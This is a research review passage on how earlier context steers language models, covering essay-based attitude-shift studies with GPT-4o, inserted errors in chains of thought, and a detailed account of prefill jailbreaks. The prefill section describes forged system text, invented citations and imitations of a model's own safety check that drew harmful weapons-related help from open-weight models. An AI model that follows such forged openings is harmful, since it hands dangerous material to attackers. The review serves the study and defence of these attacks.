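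The pilot studies suggest that the wording matters. In two early pilots on Putin, choice strengthened the effect of unfavorable essays but not clearly that of favorable ones, and a third was inconclusive. A fourth, about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, had 20 conversations per condition and found no significant effect of choice. When the researchers repeated this pilot with an extra step, in which GPT-4o had to acknowledge that it had or had not chosen freely, choice made a significant difference for both favorable and unfavorable essays.

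The averages from the two Xi pilots suggest that the difference arose mainly because the extra step led GPT-4o to discount essays it had been ordered to write. Without the extra step, ratings after favorable and unfavorable essays were 2.35 points apart when the model had a choice and 2.18 points apart when it was under orders. With the extra step, the gaps were 1.95 and 1.03. Acknowledging an order thus cut the gap by more than half, while acknowledging a free choice did not widen it. The samples are small, however, and the wording of the rating question changed slightly between the pilots. The result is consistent with dissonance theory, since an order removes responsibility, but the model could also have simply inferred that an essay written under orders reveals little about its opinions.

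GPT-4o's opinion of Putin shifted more when the user offered a choice about the essay than when the user insisted on it. This fits poorly with the explanation that GPT-4o was only trying to please a user who seemed to like or dislike Putin, since insisting should then have had the larger effect.

### Essays that came from the user

The journal version by Lehr and colleagues replaced "cognitive consistency" in the subtitle with "cognitive dissonance". Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, disputed both words. They pointed out that everything a model does depends on its context, so any effect of selfhood would have to work through context, and the two are not competing explanations. They also noted that arbitrary changes to a prompt's wording or layout can alter a model's output considerably, and saw no evidence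 that the effect of choice was any different.

They then repeated the first study three times, varying whether the model wrote the essay or the user's message included it. They ran one version through the chat website and another through OpenAI's programming interface. In the third, they supplied the whole exchange as one block of text, with the essay tagged as the model's or the user's. Ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position in every case.

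The model's ratings therefore shifted even when it had not written the essay and the essay did not appear under its own tag. This supports the context explanation for most of the effect. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from authorship, which would appear as a difference in the size of the shift. Cummins and colleagues go too far in denying that a model can meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since developers train chat models to treat the two differently. Their experiments also do not test the second study's main result, because they did not vary whether the model was offered a choice.

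In *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), the original researchers denied treating the model as a person. They said they had described it as mimicking human dissonance and had not claimed it was sentient, and they presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them.

An experiment that combined the two designs would be more informative. It would show the model the same essay as either its own or another assistant's, written either by choice or under orders, and then ask for its opinion of Putin. If choice affected the model's opinion only when the essay was its own, that would be much better evidence of something like commitment. If choice had the same effect for both authors, the model would only be judging how sincere the essay is.

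### The comparison with people

The effects Lehr and colleagues found in GPT-4o are hard to compare with those found in people, although they describe theirs as far larger. Their measure, d, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Students hold different opinions about tuition fees, whereas repeated conversations with one model produce similar answers, so the same difference in averages gives a larger d for the model. In one pilot, GPT-4o rated Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, 5 every time after choosing to write favorably about him and 4 every time after the control essay. Because the ratings didn't vary within either group, d couldn't be calculated.

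GPT-4o's shift looks more modest when measured against the range of the rating scale. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favorable essay than after choosing an unfavorable one. If each essay accounts for half of that difference, each moved the rating by about an eighth of the scale's range. The tuition essay moved students' ratings by about a seventeenth. The model's shift is then roughly twice the students', although its values of d are seven to ten times as large.

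It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was arguing against its own opinion, as the procedure used with people requires. In the first pilot, its ratings of Putin's leadership after a control essay averaged 3.98, where 4 means neither good nor bad. An essay on either side contradicts a neutral opinion only mildly, so dissonance theory gives little reason to expect a large shift. Self-perception theory fits this case better because it applies when attitudes are weak.

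The multi-laboratory replication is another problem for the claim that GPT-4o has absorbed a human tendency. The nearly 4,000 students in that study showed no effect of choice, whereas GPT-4o showed a clear one, so its behavior is closer to what textbooks report about people than to what the students did. GPT-4o's training data presumably include many accounts of these experiments, and the prompts follow the usual procedure closely, down to the researchers' shortage of essays on one side. GPT-4o could have learned the expected result from those accounts. The January 2025 preprint cites the reanalysis of the replication as support for the role of choice, but its main text does not mention the replication's finding.

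GPT-4o could show an effect of choice without any commitment of its own, either by imitating the literature or by judging the essay's sincerity. Repeating the procedure in a setting that looks nothing like a psychology experiment, but still makes clear whether the writer had a choice, could help separate these explanations. If the effect weakened there, imitation would be the more likely source.

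## Answers begun on the model's behalf

In the essay experiments, GPT-4o had a finished text in its context and then answered a separate question. A prefill is more direct because it supplies the opening words of the answer itself. If models stay consistent with what they appear to have said, opening the answer with a few words of agreement should make them much more likely to comply.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested this on 50 configurations of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute where they work, published their study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, in February. The models came from six developers and included reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all older than the current generation. Anyone who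 runs such a model can switch off outside filters, so its training is the only defence against a prefill.

### How the study counted successes

The main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers tried each request with 23 kinds of prefill in five versions, for a total of 115 attempts per request. The prefills included plain agreement, invented citations, fake instructions from the developer, and deliberately garbled text. Most were written by a separate model that had been modified not to refuse requests. Two judge models scored each output without seeing the prefill. An attempt counted as successful only if one judge classified the output as harmful and the other gave it at least 4 out of 5 for how much it would help someone do harm.

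Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The first is the share of requests for which any of the 115 attempts worked. The second is the share for which any of the five versions of the model's most effective kind of prefill worked. They also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and sorted the replies into 23 groups of five, which gave each rate a baseline with the same number of attempts.

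An attack's success rate can be much higher if a request counts as a success when any one of many attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time would then succeed on about 10% of requests within five attempts and about 90% within 115. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, because some requests are easier than others, so the actual increase is usually smaller.

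| Model | Where the prefill went | No prefill, best group of 5 (%) | No prefill, any of 115 (%) | Best kind of prefill, any of 5 (%) | All prefills, any of 115 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Reasoning | 53.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | Reasoning | 15.6 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Reasoning | 7.8 | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
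| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Answer | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning left empty | Answer | 14.5 | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100.0 |

Without any prefill, more attempts alone raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of harmful help from 53.6% to 83.2%. GLM-4.7's rate barely changed, so it must have given harmful help on much the same requests each time and refused the rest.

An attacker needs only one success, so the last column is a reasonable estimate of the danger, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a single opening influences a model. Some of the gain may also come from variety, because the baseline repeats one prompt 115 times while the prefills are 115 different texts. Meincke and colleagues found that small changes of wording had large effects on GPT-4o mini. Variety matters less for the best kind of prefill, which had only five versions and still raised success by more than 30 percentage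 points on all six models.

Larger models were not safer. Among three sizes of Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the success rate over all prefills rose from 69.8% on the smallest to 84.4% on the largest. The researchers also tested a version of Qwen3-Next Thinking whose parameters had been edited to remove its refusals. Five plain requests to that version succeeded 78.2% of the time, about as often as 115 prefills did on the unedited model.

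### Agreement matters less than content

Comparing kinds of prefill is more informative about consistency than looking at the overall success rates. Averaged over the six models in the table, a generic statement of willingness to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while a statement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. These figures count a request as a success if any of five versions worked, so the average success rate of a single generic statement was between 3.9% and 19.6%.

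Three other kinds did better. Text imitating a system instruction averaged 73.7%, an invented scholarly citation on the topic 67.5%, and the opening line of a set of instructions 67.3%. Neither the citation nor the opening line contains a promise. Of the 23 kinds, the one closest to the foot-in-the-door technique was text claiming that the model had already discussed the matter with the user. It was not among the three most effective.

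The commitment explanation can account for the gap between the two statements of agreement, since a specific promise may bind more firmly than a vague one. It explains less well why the citation and the opening line succeeded more often than either promise. The context explanation predicts this order fairly well, since a text that has already started on the harmful topic leaves fewer likely continuations than a vague offer of help. Weng and colleagues found something similar in escalating conversations, where the exchanges closest to the final request accounted for most of the effect.

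Every prefill in these tests appeared under the model's own tag, so the tests cannot show whether the same words would have had less effect under another speaker's tag.

### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

For most of the reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the chain of thought. When attacks on these models succeeded, the models typically produced nearly all of the harmful material in the chain of thought, then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted such outputs as successes because the reasoning usually contained well-organized, usable information. They do not report how often the models refused.

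Counting these cases as successful attacks makes sense if the attacker can read the reasoning. But they also suggest that agreement with its own earlier text is not the strongest influence on a model. If it were, the model would rarely refuse after writing harmful reasoning. Here the attacker supplied only the opening words, and the model wrote the rest of that reasoning itself, under its own tag, before giving an answer that contradicted it. A study that judged only final answers would record the same outputs as safe, so attack success rates for reasoning models are comparable only when the judges read the same parts of the output.

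This may be because the model still writes the first words of its answer itself when only its reasoning is prefilled. The study did not test this directly.

Counting reasoning may also affect the baseline. Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help on 83.2% of requests over 115 attempts when it reasoned, but on 14.0% when the researchers made it skip the reasoning. For Qwen3 32B, the rates were 65.9% and 8.9%. Reasoning may have made the answers more compliant, or the judges may have been responding to material that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answers. The published rates do not separate these possibilities.

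GPT-OSS 120B shows the opposite pattern, with reasoning giving it substantial protection. Without a prefill, it gave harmful help on 0.6% of requests when it reasoned and on 29.6% when its reasoning was empty. It also resisted generic text placed in its reasoning, which had a success rate of 25% over all 115 attempts. It usually went on to explain briefly why the request was not allowed, then refused. When the reasoning was empty and the prefills were in the answer, at least one attempt succeeded on every request.

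### Text in the manner of the model's own safety check

Struppek and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS usually begins its reasoning with a short assessment of whether it may answer. They wrote text resembling that assessment, but with the opposite verdict, and placed it in the reasoning. This succeeded on 92.2% of requests, compared with 17.3% for the best single kind of generic text in the same position.

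One of the generic kinds also imitated a safety check and found the request acceptable. None of the generic kinds exceeded 17.3% in GPT-OSS's reasoning, so a favorable verdict in another style was evidently not enough. This is close to the comparison of styles that could separate the context and authorship explanations, and it favors authorship.

However, the two fake assessments may have differed in length and detail as well as in manner, so the comparison isn't clean. The context explanation could also account for the result. GPT-OSS presumably saw many assessments of this form in training, each followed by an answer that matched the verdict, so seeing the form again would make such an answer likely without the model registering who wrote the assessment. Putting the same text in the user's section of the conversation would be a better test, and several groups have since tried imitated reasoning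 there.

The model seems to have kept reasoning more or less normally after the tailored text. On a set of math problems, the tailored prefill lowered its score by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 10 to 54 points for nearly all of the generic prefills used with empty reasoning.

Qwen3-Next Thinking was also more vulnerable to inserted text that matched its own style. Text imitating how it reasons about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the most effective generic text. Success rose to 83.8% when the researchers also ended the reasoning immediately after the inserted text, which suggests that further reasoning sometimes helped the model recover.

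All of these rates come from automated judges, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful material was correct. They inspected some outputs by hand and found a few judging errors in each direction, too few to change the overall results.

### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They argued that safety training makes a refusal very likely in the first few tokens of an answer but has much less effect on later tokens, which is where the model starts after a prefill. They proposed training models to refuse later in an answer too.

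Their account describes behavior from the outside. Kwon, an independent researcher, looked for the failure inside the network in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters that does not write out a chain of thought. It refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, but 3% after a three-word prefill.

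The same prefill worked on the other models Kwon tried, but less well on the larger ones. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

#### The model's reading of the request

Kwon first tested whether the model still represented the request as harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the user's request. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the probe's scores averaged 0.975 for the requests that the model complied with after the prefill, 0.966 for the same set of harmful requests when the model refused them, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

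As Kwon acknowledges, the prefill could not have changed this reading. A language model computes its state at each position from the text up to that position, so later text cannot affect it. The finding is that the model complied despite a strong internal signal of harm.

The signal did have some influence when the prefill was weaker. With a noncommittal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29, and the requests it refused tended to have higher harm scores. The scores predicted refusal moderately well, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). The request's length and number of alarming words barely predicted refusal. So the full-strength prefill seems to have overridden a signal that otherwise affects whether the model refuses.

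#### Where refusal fails

Kwon locates the failure in the early part of the response. Kwon added the harm signal back to the model's internal state, at a layer partway through the network, and varied which positions received it. Adding the signal across the prefill and the next 18 tokens brought back refusals on 41% of requests, and adding it to only the first half of that window brought them back on 42%. The second half alone brought back only 6%, even at double strength, and the first generated position alone brought back 9%.

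The intervention had to include the prefill's own tokens. Adding the signal only to the tokens the model had generated restored at most 3% of refusals. The intervention restored 86% of refusals after a one-word prefill, but only 6% to 12% after a long and specific one. This agrees with FAR.AI's finding that prefills about the request itself are more effective than vague ones.

Part of this recovery came from simply disturbing the model. In a closely related test, adding the harm signal restored refusal on 48% of requests, while adding a random signal of the same size restored it on an average of 14%. In another intervention, Kwon measured the average difference between the model's state when refusing and when complying, then added that difference during the first half of new responses. Refusals rose from almost none to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

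Removing any one of the model's 336 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, left its refusals of plain requests intact. So did removing a whole layer of attention from the middle of the network. Kwon concludes that refusal is spread widely through the model's components, but that its weak point is the start of the response.

#### Ordinary continuation

Kwon then blocked the model from attending to the prefill during the early part of its response. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of outputs with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. The results barely changed when Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or blocked attention to the prefill later in the response.

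The most informative control used the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. Blocking early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, blocking early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%. Models therefore seem to keep following the prefill mainly because any language model tends to continue the text it is given. Safety training mostly changes what happens when a model stops following the prefill: the trained model tends to go back to refusing, which the base model has not learned to do.

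This control is the best evidence so far for the context explanation, because it concerns the mechanism and not just the outcome. It shows that the effect doesn't depend on anything safety training added, such as a learned habit of standing by an assistant's earlier answers. But it wouldn't detect whether the base model had already learned from human writing to imitate people who keep their word. Kwon also never presented the same opening as someone else's words, so the study doesn't test whether authorship matters.

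In another of Kwon's controls, the prefill was an agreeable opening about a harmless subject. The model then refused almost none of the harmful requests, but it didn't produce harmful instructions either, whereas 47% of its outputs contained them after the real prefill. The agreeable words were enough to prevent refusals, but they led to harmful instructions only when the opening also pointed toward harm. Openings with no agreement in them prevented refusals about as well, so it is hard to interpret this effect as the model keeping a promise.

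Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, both with under 4 billion parameters. On the safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, blocking attention reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals. The same mechanism may not apply to GPT-OSS, which appears to have learned to check a request in its reasoning before it starts the answer. A few words at the start of its reasoning were rarely enough, and the attacker had to forge the check itself.

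### Which services still accept prefills

A company that serves its model over the internet can reject a prefill before the model sees it. Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers' APIs supported prefilling. Anthropic's rules on prefilling changed considerably during the year.

Anthropic used to recommend starting the model's answer for it. Its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which was online in July 2025, presented this as a way to control an answer's format and to keep the model in character during role-play, an honest use of self-consistency pressure.

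According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did not support prefilled answers when it launched on February 5. In the October 7 notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warns developers moving from Haiku 4.5 that a prefill can now return an error.

A second rule applies to reasoning from earlier in a conversation, which developers who use Claude through the programming interface receive in encrypted form and send back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are the same as when the model produced it, and the request fails if they differ. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, but only to accounts created since August 31 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

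Anthropic introduced the check to stop distillation (training another model on Claude's output without permission), not prefill attacks, but it also prevents developers from changing a conversation while keeping the genuine reasoning that followed. Developers can still send altered messages if they choose to have the affected reasoning removed, so the model could still receive an earlier answer that it never gave.

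Anthropic also continues to test its models' resistance to prefills. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefills and to harmful instructions from developers. Such tests are harder to interpret if a model can recognize inserted text, a problem that Wang, Mahajan and colleagues raise in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* for safety research that relies on prefilling.

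## Wrong steps inserted into mathematical and scientific reasoning

Whether a model continues a prefilled harmful answer depends on how strongly the earlier text influences it and how strongly its safety training opposes that influence. Mathematics and science problems let researchers study the effect of earlier text without safety training interfering. They can insert wrong or irrelevant text into a model's chain of thought and check whether the model still reaches the right answer. Two groups have done this on a large scale, partly with the same models, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

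### Unhelpful openings

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started the chain of thought with one of four kinds of text. Rambling text was filler with no information about the problem. Irrelevant text was a model's reasoning about a different question. Misdirecting text solved a slightly altered version of the question. Incorrect text worked on the right question but reached a wrong answer, and came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that often makes mistakes. They also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting texts to their first tenth, which often only restates the question and outlines a plan.

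They mainly tested the R1-Distill models, five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The 2,064 questions came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

Before inserting any of the texts, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether each one was helpful. The larger models almost always identified irrelevant text, and most models also did well on rambling and misdirecting text, but every model did much worse on incorrect reasoning. The models approved sound reasoning far more reliably than they rejected flawed reasoning, so they may tend to approve anything that addresses the question.

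A model's ability to recognize the text helped little once the text was in its own chain of thought. Without an insertion, each model averaged more than 70% correct across the benchmarks, and every kind of insertion lowered that figure. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, equivalent to a drop from 75% correct to 6%. Incorrect, irrelevant and full-length misdirecting texts did the most damage.

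Larger models were no better at recovering from irrelevant text, and after a short irrelevant opening they did worse, with the smallest model scoring 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models were also no better at recovering.

Yang and colleagues read 60 attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model that followed a short irrelevant opening, 30 of them successes and 30 failures. In 16 of the successes, the model detected partway through that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it returned to the right question only in its final response, after the chain of thought, and the other 5 were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the manner of the inserted text. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the failures, but only to check a step within the wrong problem.

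Yang and colleagues also found that the model gave more attention to the user's question when it recovered. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Kwon's experiment, in which blocking a model's attention to a prefill made the model less likely to follow it.

In a final test, the researchers inserted a harmful question and a short argument for answering it into the model's reasoning, after the user had asked something harmless. The smallest model in each of the three families was the least likely to give harmful help. By contrast, when nearly the same text came from the user, larger R1-Distill models resisted better than smaller ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who supplied the text, because the harmful question was the user's request only when the user supplied it, and was otherwise a digression.

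### One altered step in a sound chain

Models recovered much better in experiments by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, February 2026). They collected chains of thought that had led each model to a correct answer. They then cut each chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made a change at the cut, and let the same model continue. They tested nine open-weight models, including several R1-Distill models and the largest EXAONE Deep model.

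They made seven kinds of change:

- adding a correct next step from another model
- paraphrasing all the reasoning so far
- scattering random characters through the last step
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong next step
- adding an invented mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the opening of an unrelated chain of thought

The test set consisted of 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every tested model had solved, so a failure should come from the change, not the problem's difficulty. The model continued each altered chain eight times, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were right, a criterion they call majority robustness. Across all models and problems, they generated about 2.9 million continuations.

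Most models scored close to 100% after most of the changes. Early changes lowered scores more than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well.

Repeated errors barely reduced the strongest models' accuracy. In one test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, letting the model write a paragraph after each. QwQ-32B answered 99.8% correctly after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The R1-Distill model with 7 billion parameters fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the smallest model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. If accepting one error made a model more likely to accept the next, the strongest models should have lost much more accuracy.

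Majority robustness is a lenient measure, however. If every continuation independently had an 80% chance of being right, about 94% of problems would still pass. The selection of problems, by contrast, can make weak models look less robust than they are. A weak model may have solved some of the problems by luck the first time, so it would probably have failed on some of them even without any change.

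Von Recum and colleagues also measured how well models find the first wrong step in an existing chain of reasoning. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. QwQ-32B found the wrong step 95% of the time in a task about tracking shuffled objects, but only 53% of the time in a word-sorting task. GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, found it 62% and 35% of the time on the same two tasks.

### Why the results differ

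| | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the inserted text | The very start of the chain of thought | 10% to 90% of the way through |
| Reasoning by the model before it | None | Part of a chain that led to the right answer |
| Amount of text changed | From a tenth of a chain to a whole one | One step, except when paraphrasing |
| Problems | Mostly whole benchmarks | Only problems that every tested model had solved |
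| Score | Average accuracy | Share of problems with at least five right answers out of eight |

The most important difference is probably how much of the context still supports the right answer. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, a single bad step follows a stretch of sound reasoning about the right problem. In those by Yang and colleagues, the context contained no sound reasoning, so only the user's question supported the right answer. Their full-length texts also ended with a conclusion, so the model had little to do except repeat it. The context explanation predicts good recovery in the first case and poor recovery in the second.

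The results are also closer when the designs are more alike. The nearest equivalent to Yang's irrelevant openings is the unrelated reasoning that von Recum and colleagues inserted 10% of the way through. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after this text raised majority robustness by an average of 20.5 percentage points across the models, compared with only 0.9 points after a wrong step inserted at the same place. Because robustness cannot exceed 100%, it must have averaged below 80% after the unrelated text without "Wait", even though every model had solved every problem. An early change of subject therefore did substantial harm even in this more favorable setting. The largest EXAONE Deep model was especially vulnerable, which fits Yang's finding that larger models in this family were no less vulnerable to irrelevant openings.

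Selecting solvable problems must have raised the scores in the later study, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. Yang's models could answer more than 70% of the questions unaided, so a loss of 92% has to include many questions they could solve.

Von Recum and colleagues consider the earlier design less realistic because it uses none of the model's own reasoning and resembles an attack. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how often models go wrong in ordinary use. But the earlier design is a harsher test and more relevant to manipulation, since an attacker who can write into the reasoning can also choose how it begins.

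#### Does it matter who wrote the reasoning?

If models hold more firmly to their own text, they should recover less often from errors inserted into their own reasoning than into another model's. Von Recum and colleagues tested this indirectly by having models continue one another's altered reasoning chains from the 30% point. QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% of problems with its own chains, and on 98.4% and 97.1% with chains from two weaker models. The smallest model was robust on 65.3% with its own chains and on about 67% with chains from either of the two stronger models. The smallest model did slightly worse with its own chains, as predicted, but QwQ-32B did slightly better. The chains also differed in quality, which could account for such small gaps.

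*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) interrupted models' chains of thought with reasoning about something else, taken either from the tested model or from a different one. Models recovered about equally well from both, which is evidence against the version of the authorship explanation in which a model recognizes its own style. However, the inserted text was always inside the model's reasoning block, so the result does not show what would happen if the same text were tagged as another speaker's.

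### Doubt as a means of recovery

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often gave the right final answer after an inserted error had corrupted the chain of thought, even though they never corrected their reasoning. Struppek and colleagues similarly saw models refuse after harmful reasoning.

Other recoveries begin with explicit doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change questioned the reasoning so far. In unaltered reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The proportion rose sharply after noise, wrong steps and unrelated text, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least after harmless changes. In one example, a model paused to check a correct step from another model, then accepted it.

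Doubt was only slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer, so it is far from sufficient. One reason, shown by the failures Yang reports, is that a model can question many of its steps without checking whether it is solving the right problem.

#### What paraphrasing removed

Paraphrasing reduced doubt instead. When another model reworded the reasoning, it removed most of the hesitations and self-corrections, so only 6.8% of the sentences expressed doubt. The tested model then continued with similar confidence, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its own sentences.

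After paraphrasing, the reasoning also became 22% to 62% shorter on seven of the nine models and more than three times as long on the other two. One of those two, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote more than four times as much after every kind of change, so paraphrasing was probably not the cause there. Of the seven changes, paraphrasing lowered accuracy the most consistently, although scores generally stayed high.

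The authorship explanation seems to predict more doubt after paraphrasing, because the reworded text no longer looks like the model's own. A probe could tell paraphrased reasoning from the original with 99.6% accuracy, so information about the difference was available inside the model. Yet the model's output expressed less doubt about the paraphrased text. The context explanation accounts for this more easily, because confident text is usually followed by more confident text.

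It is less certain that the loss of doubt caused the loss of accuracy. Paraphrasing changed the whole chain, not just one step, and GPT-5.1 classified 2% to 8% of the paraphrases as not equivalent to the original. Adding "Wait" after the paraphrased text provides a partial test. On the logic problems, this raised majority robustness by 3.0 points when the researchers had paraphrased the first 10% of the reasoning, but by 0.2 points when they had paraphrased 90%.

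#### Prompts to reconsider

Adding "Wait" raised majority robustness on the logic problems by 4.5 points at the earliest cut and 1.4 points at the latest, averaged over all seven changes. Most of the gain came from chains interrupted by unrelated reasoning. After wrong steps and invented facts, adding "Wait" changed robustness by about one point at most, partly because models already recovered from nearly all of them.

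Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt in experiments where accuracy had more room to improve. A general instruction to look for mistakes, added to the original instructions, changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted text with a short sentence of reconsideration helped much more, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting texts and by 2 to 13 points after the other texts. Even then, accuracy after the incorrect and full-length misdirecting texts was at most about half of normal.

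The same tendency that keeps a model following a wrong step can therefore help it recover. A few words of doubt in the reasoning make the model likely to express more doubt, whereas all the inserted text that follows an instruction in the prompt can weaken that instruction's effect. The two prompts differed in position, wording and apparent author, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences made the sentence in the reasoning more effective.

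#### Errors that models detect but do not correct

The models in Yang's study could often recognize text as unhelpful but not recover from it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap inside models. They trained a probe on models' internal states to predict whether a chain of thought would reach the right answer, and it achieved an AUC of 0.95 (chance is 0.5). A classifier that read only the text reached 0.59. The models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong chains (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). The probe also worked on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with an AUC of 0.85.

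The probe already reached 0.79 after the first step, when many chains were unlikely to contain an error yet. It may therefore partly detect that a problem is hard for the model, rather than that the model has made an error.

Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the reasoning, and concluded that it reflects the quality of the computation but doesn't control it. Kwon's harm signal did bring back some refusals. The difference makes sense because a refusal requires only a change of direction, while a correct solution also requires the right mathematics.

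### Anchoring without outside text

A model can also hold to a wrong answer when every word of the reasoning is its own. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested five reasoning models released in the second half of 2025, including two sizes of GPT-OSS. Each model first solved a problem. The researchers then kept the first three quarters of its chain of thought, had the model write the rest again, and compared the two answers. They estimated two probabilities:

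r_C = P(same answer again | first answer right)

r_W = P(same answer again | first answer wrong)

The models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 95.5% of its right answers and 61.7% of its wrong ones. The gap was smallest for Nemotron 2 on a set of science olympiad problems, where it repeated 45.0% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues use this difference to improve majority voting over several sampled answers by giving more weight to answers that the model repeats.

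This difference alone is not evidence of anchoring, because a model that solved the problem from the beginning each time would also repeat right answers more often. The right answer is usually more common than any particular wrong one. A better test is whether repetition increases as the model keeps more of its earlier reasoning. Iwase and colleagues measured this on GPT-OSS-20B.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers repeated (%), keeping 25% / 50% / 75% | Right answers repeated (%), keeping 25% / 50% / 75% |
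|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 5.9 / 8.6 / 14.0 | 45.0 / 48.1 / 55.4 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 12.3 / 18.1 / 29.7 | 60.2 / 67.8 / 78.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.1 / 28.6 / 42.6 | 73.0 / 78.6 / 87.8 |
| Brumo 2025 | 16.5 / 18.3 / 39.0 | 67.6 / 74.8 / 82.8 |

On each benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B repeated a wrong answer about 2.4 times as often when it kept 75% of its reasoning as when it kept 25%. Nobody had altered the text or supplied a misleading opening, so earlier reasoning can evidently make a model more likely to repeat an error without any manipulation. But even when it kept 75%, the model changed more than half of its wrong answers on every benchmark, sometimes to another wrong answer.

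Right answers also became more stable as the model kept more text, so the effect is not specific to errors. Keeping more of a calculation leaves fewer ways for it to end. Rewriting the last quarter did not make the answers more accurate on average. This is expected, because redoing the end of an ordinary chain produces another ordinary chain, and the model loses about as many right answers as it gains. All three explanations are compatible with these results, and Iwase and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism.

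#### The point where recovery becomes unlikely

Some reasoning chains have a fairly definite point after which recovery is rare. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026) took failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems by the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points, and generated 16 continuations from each point. In its examples, the model usually found the right answer from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low for the later ones.

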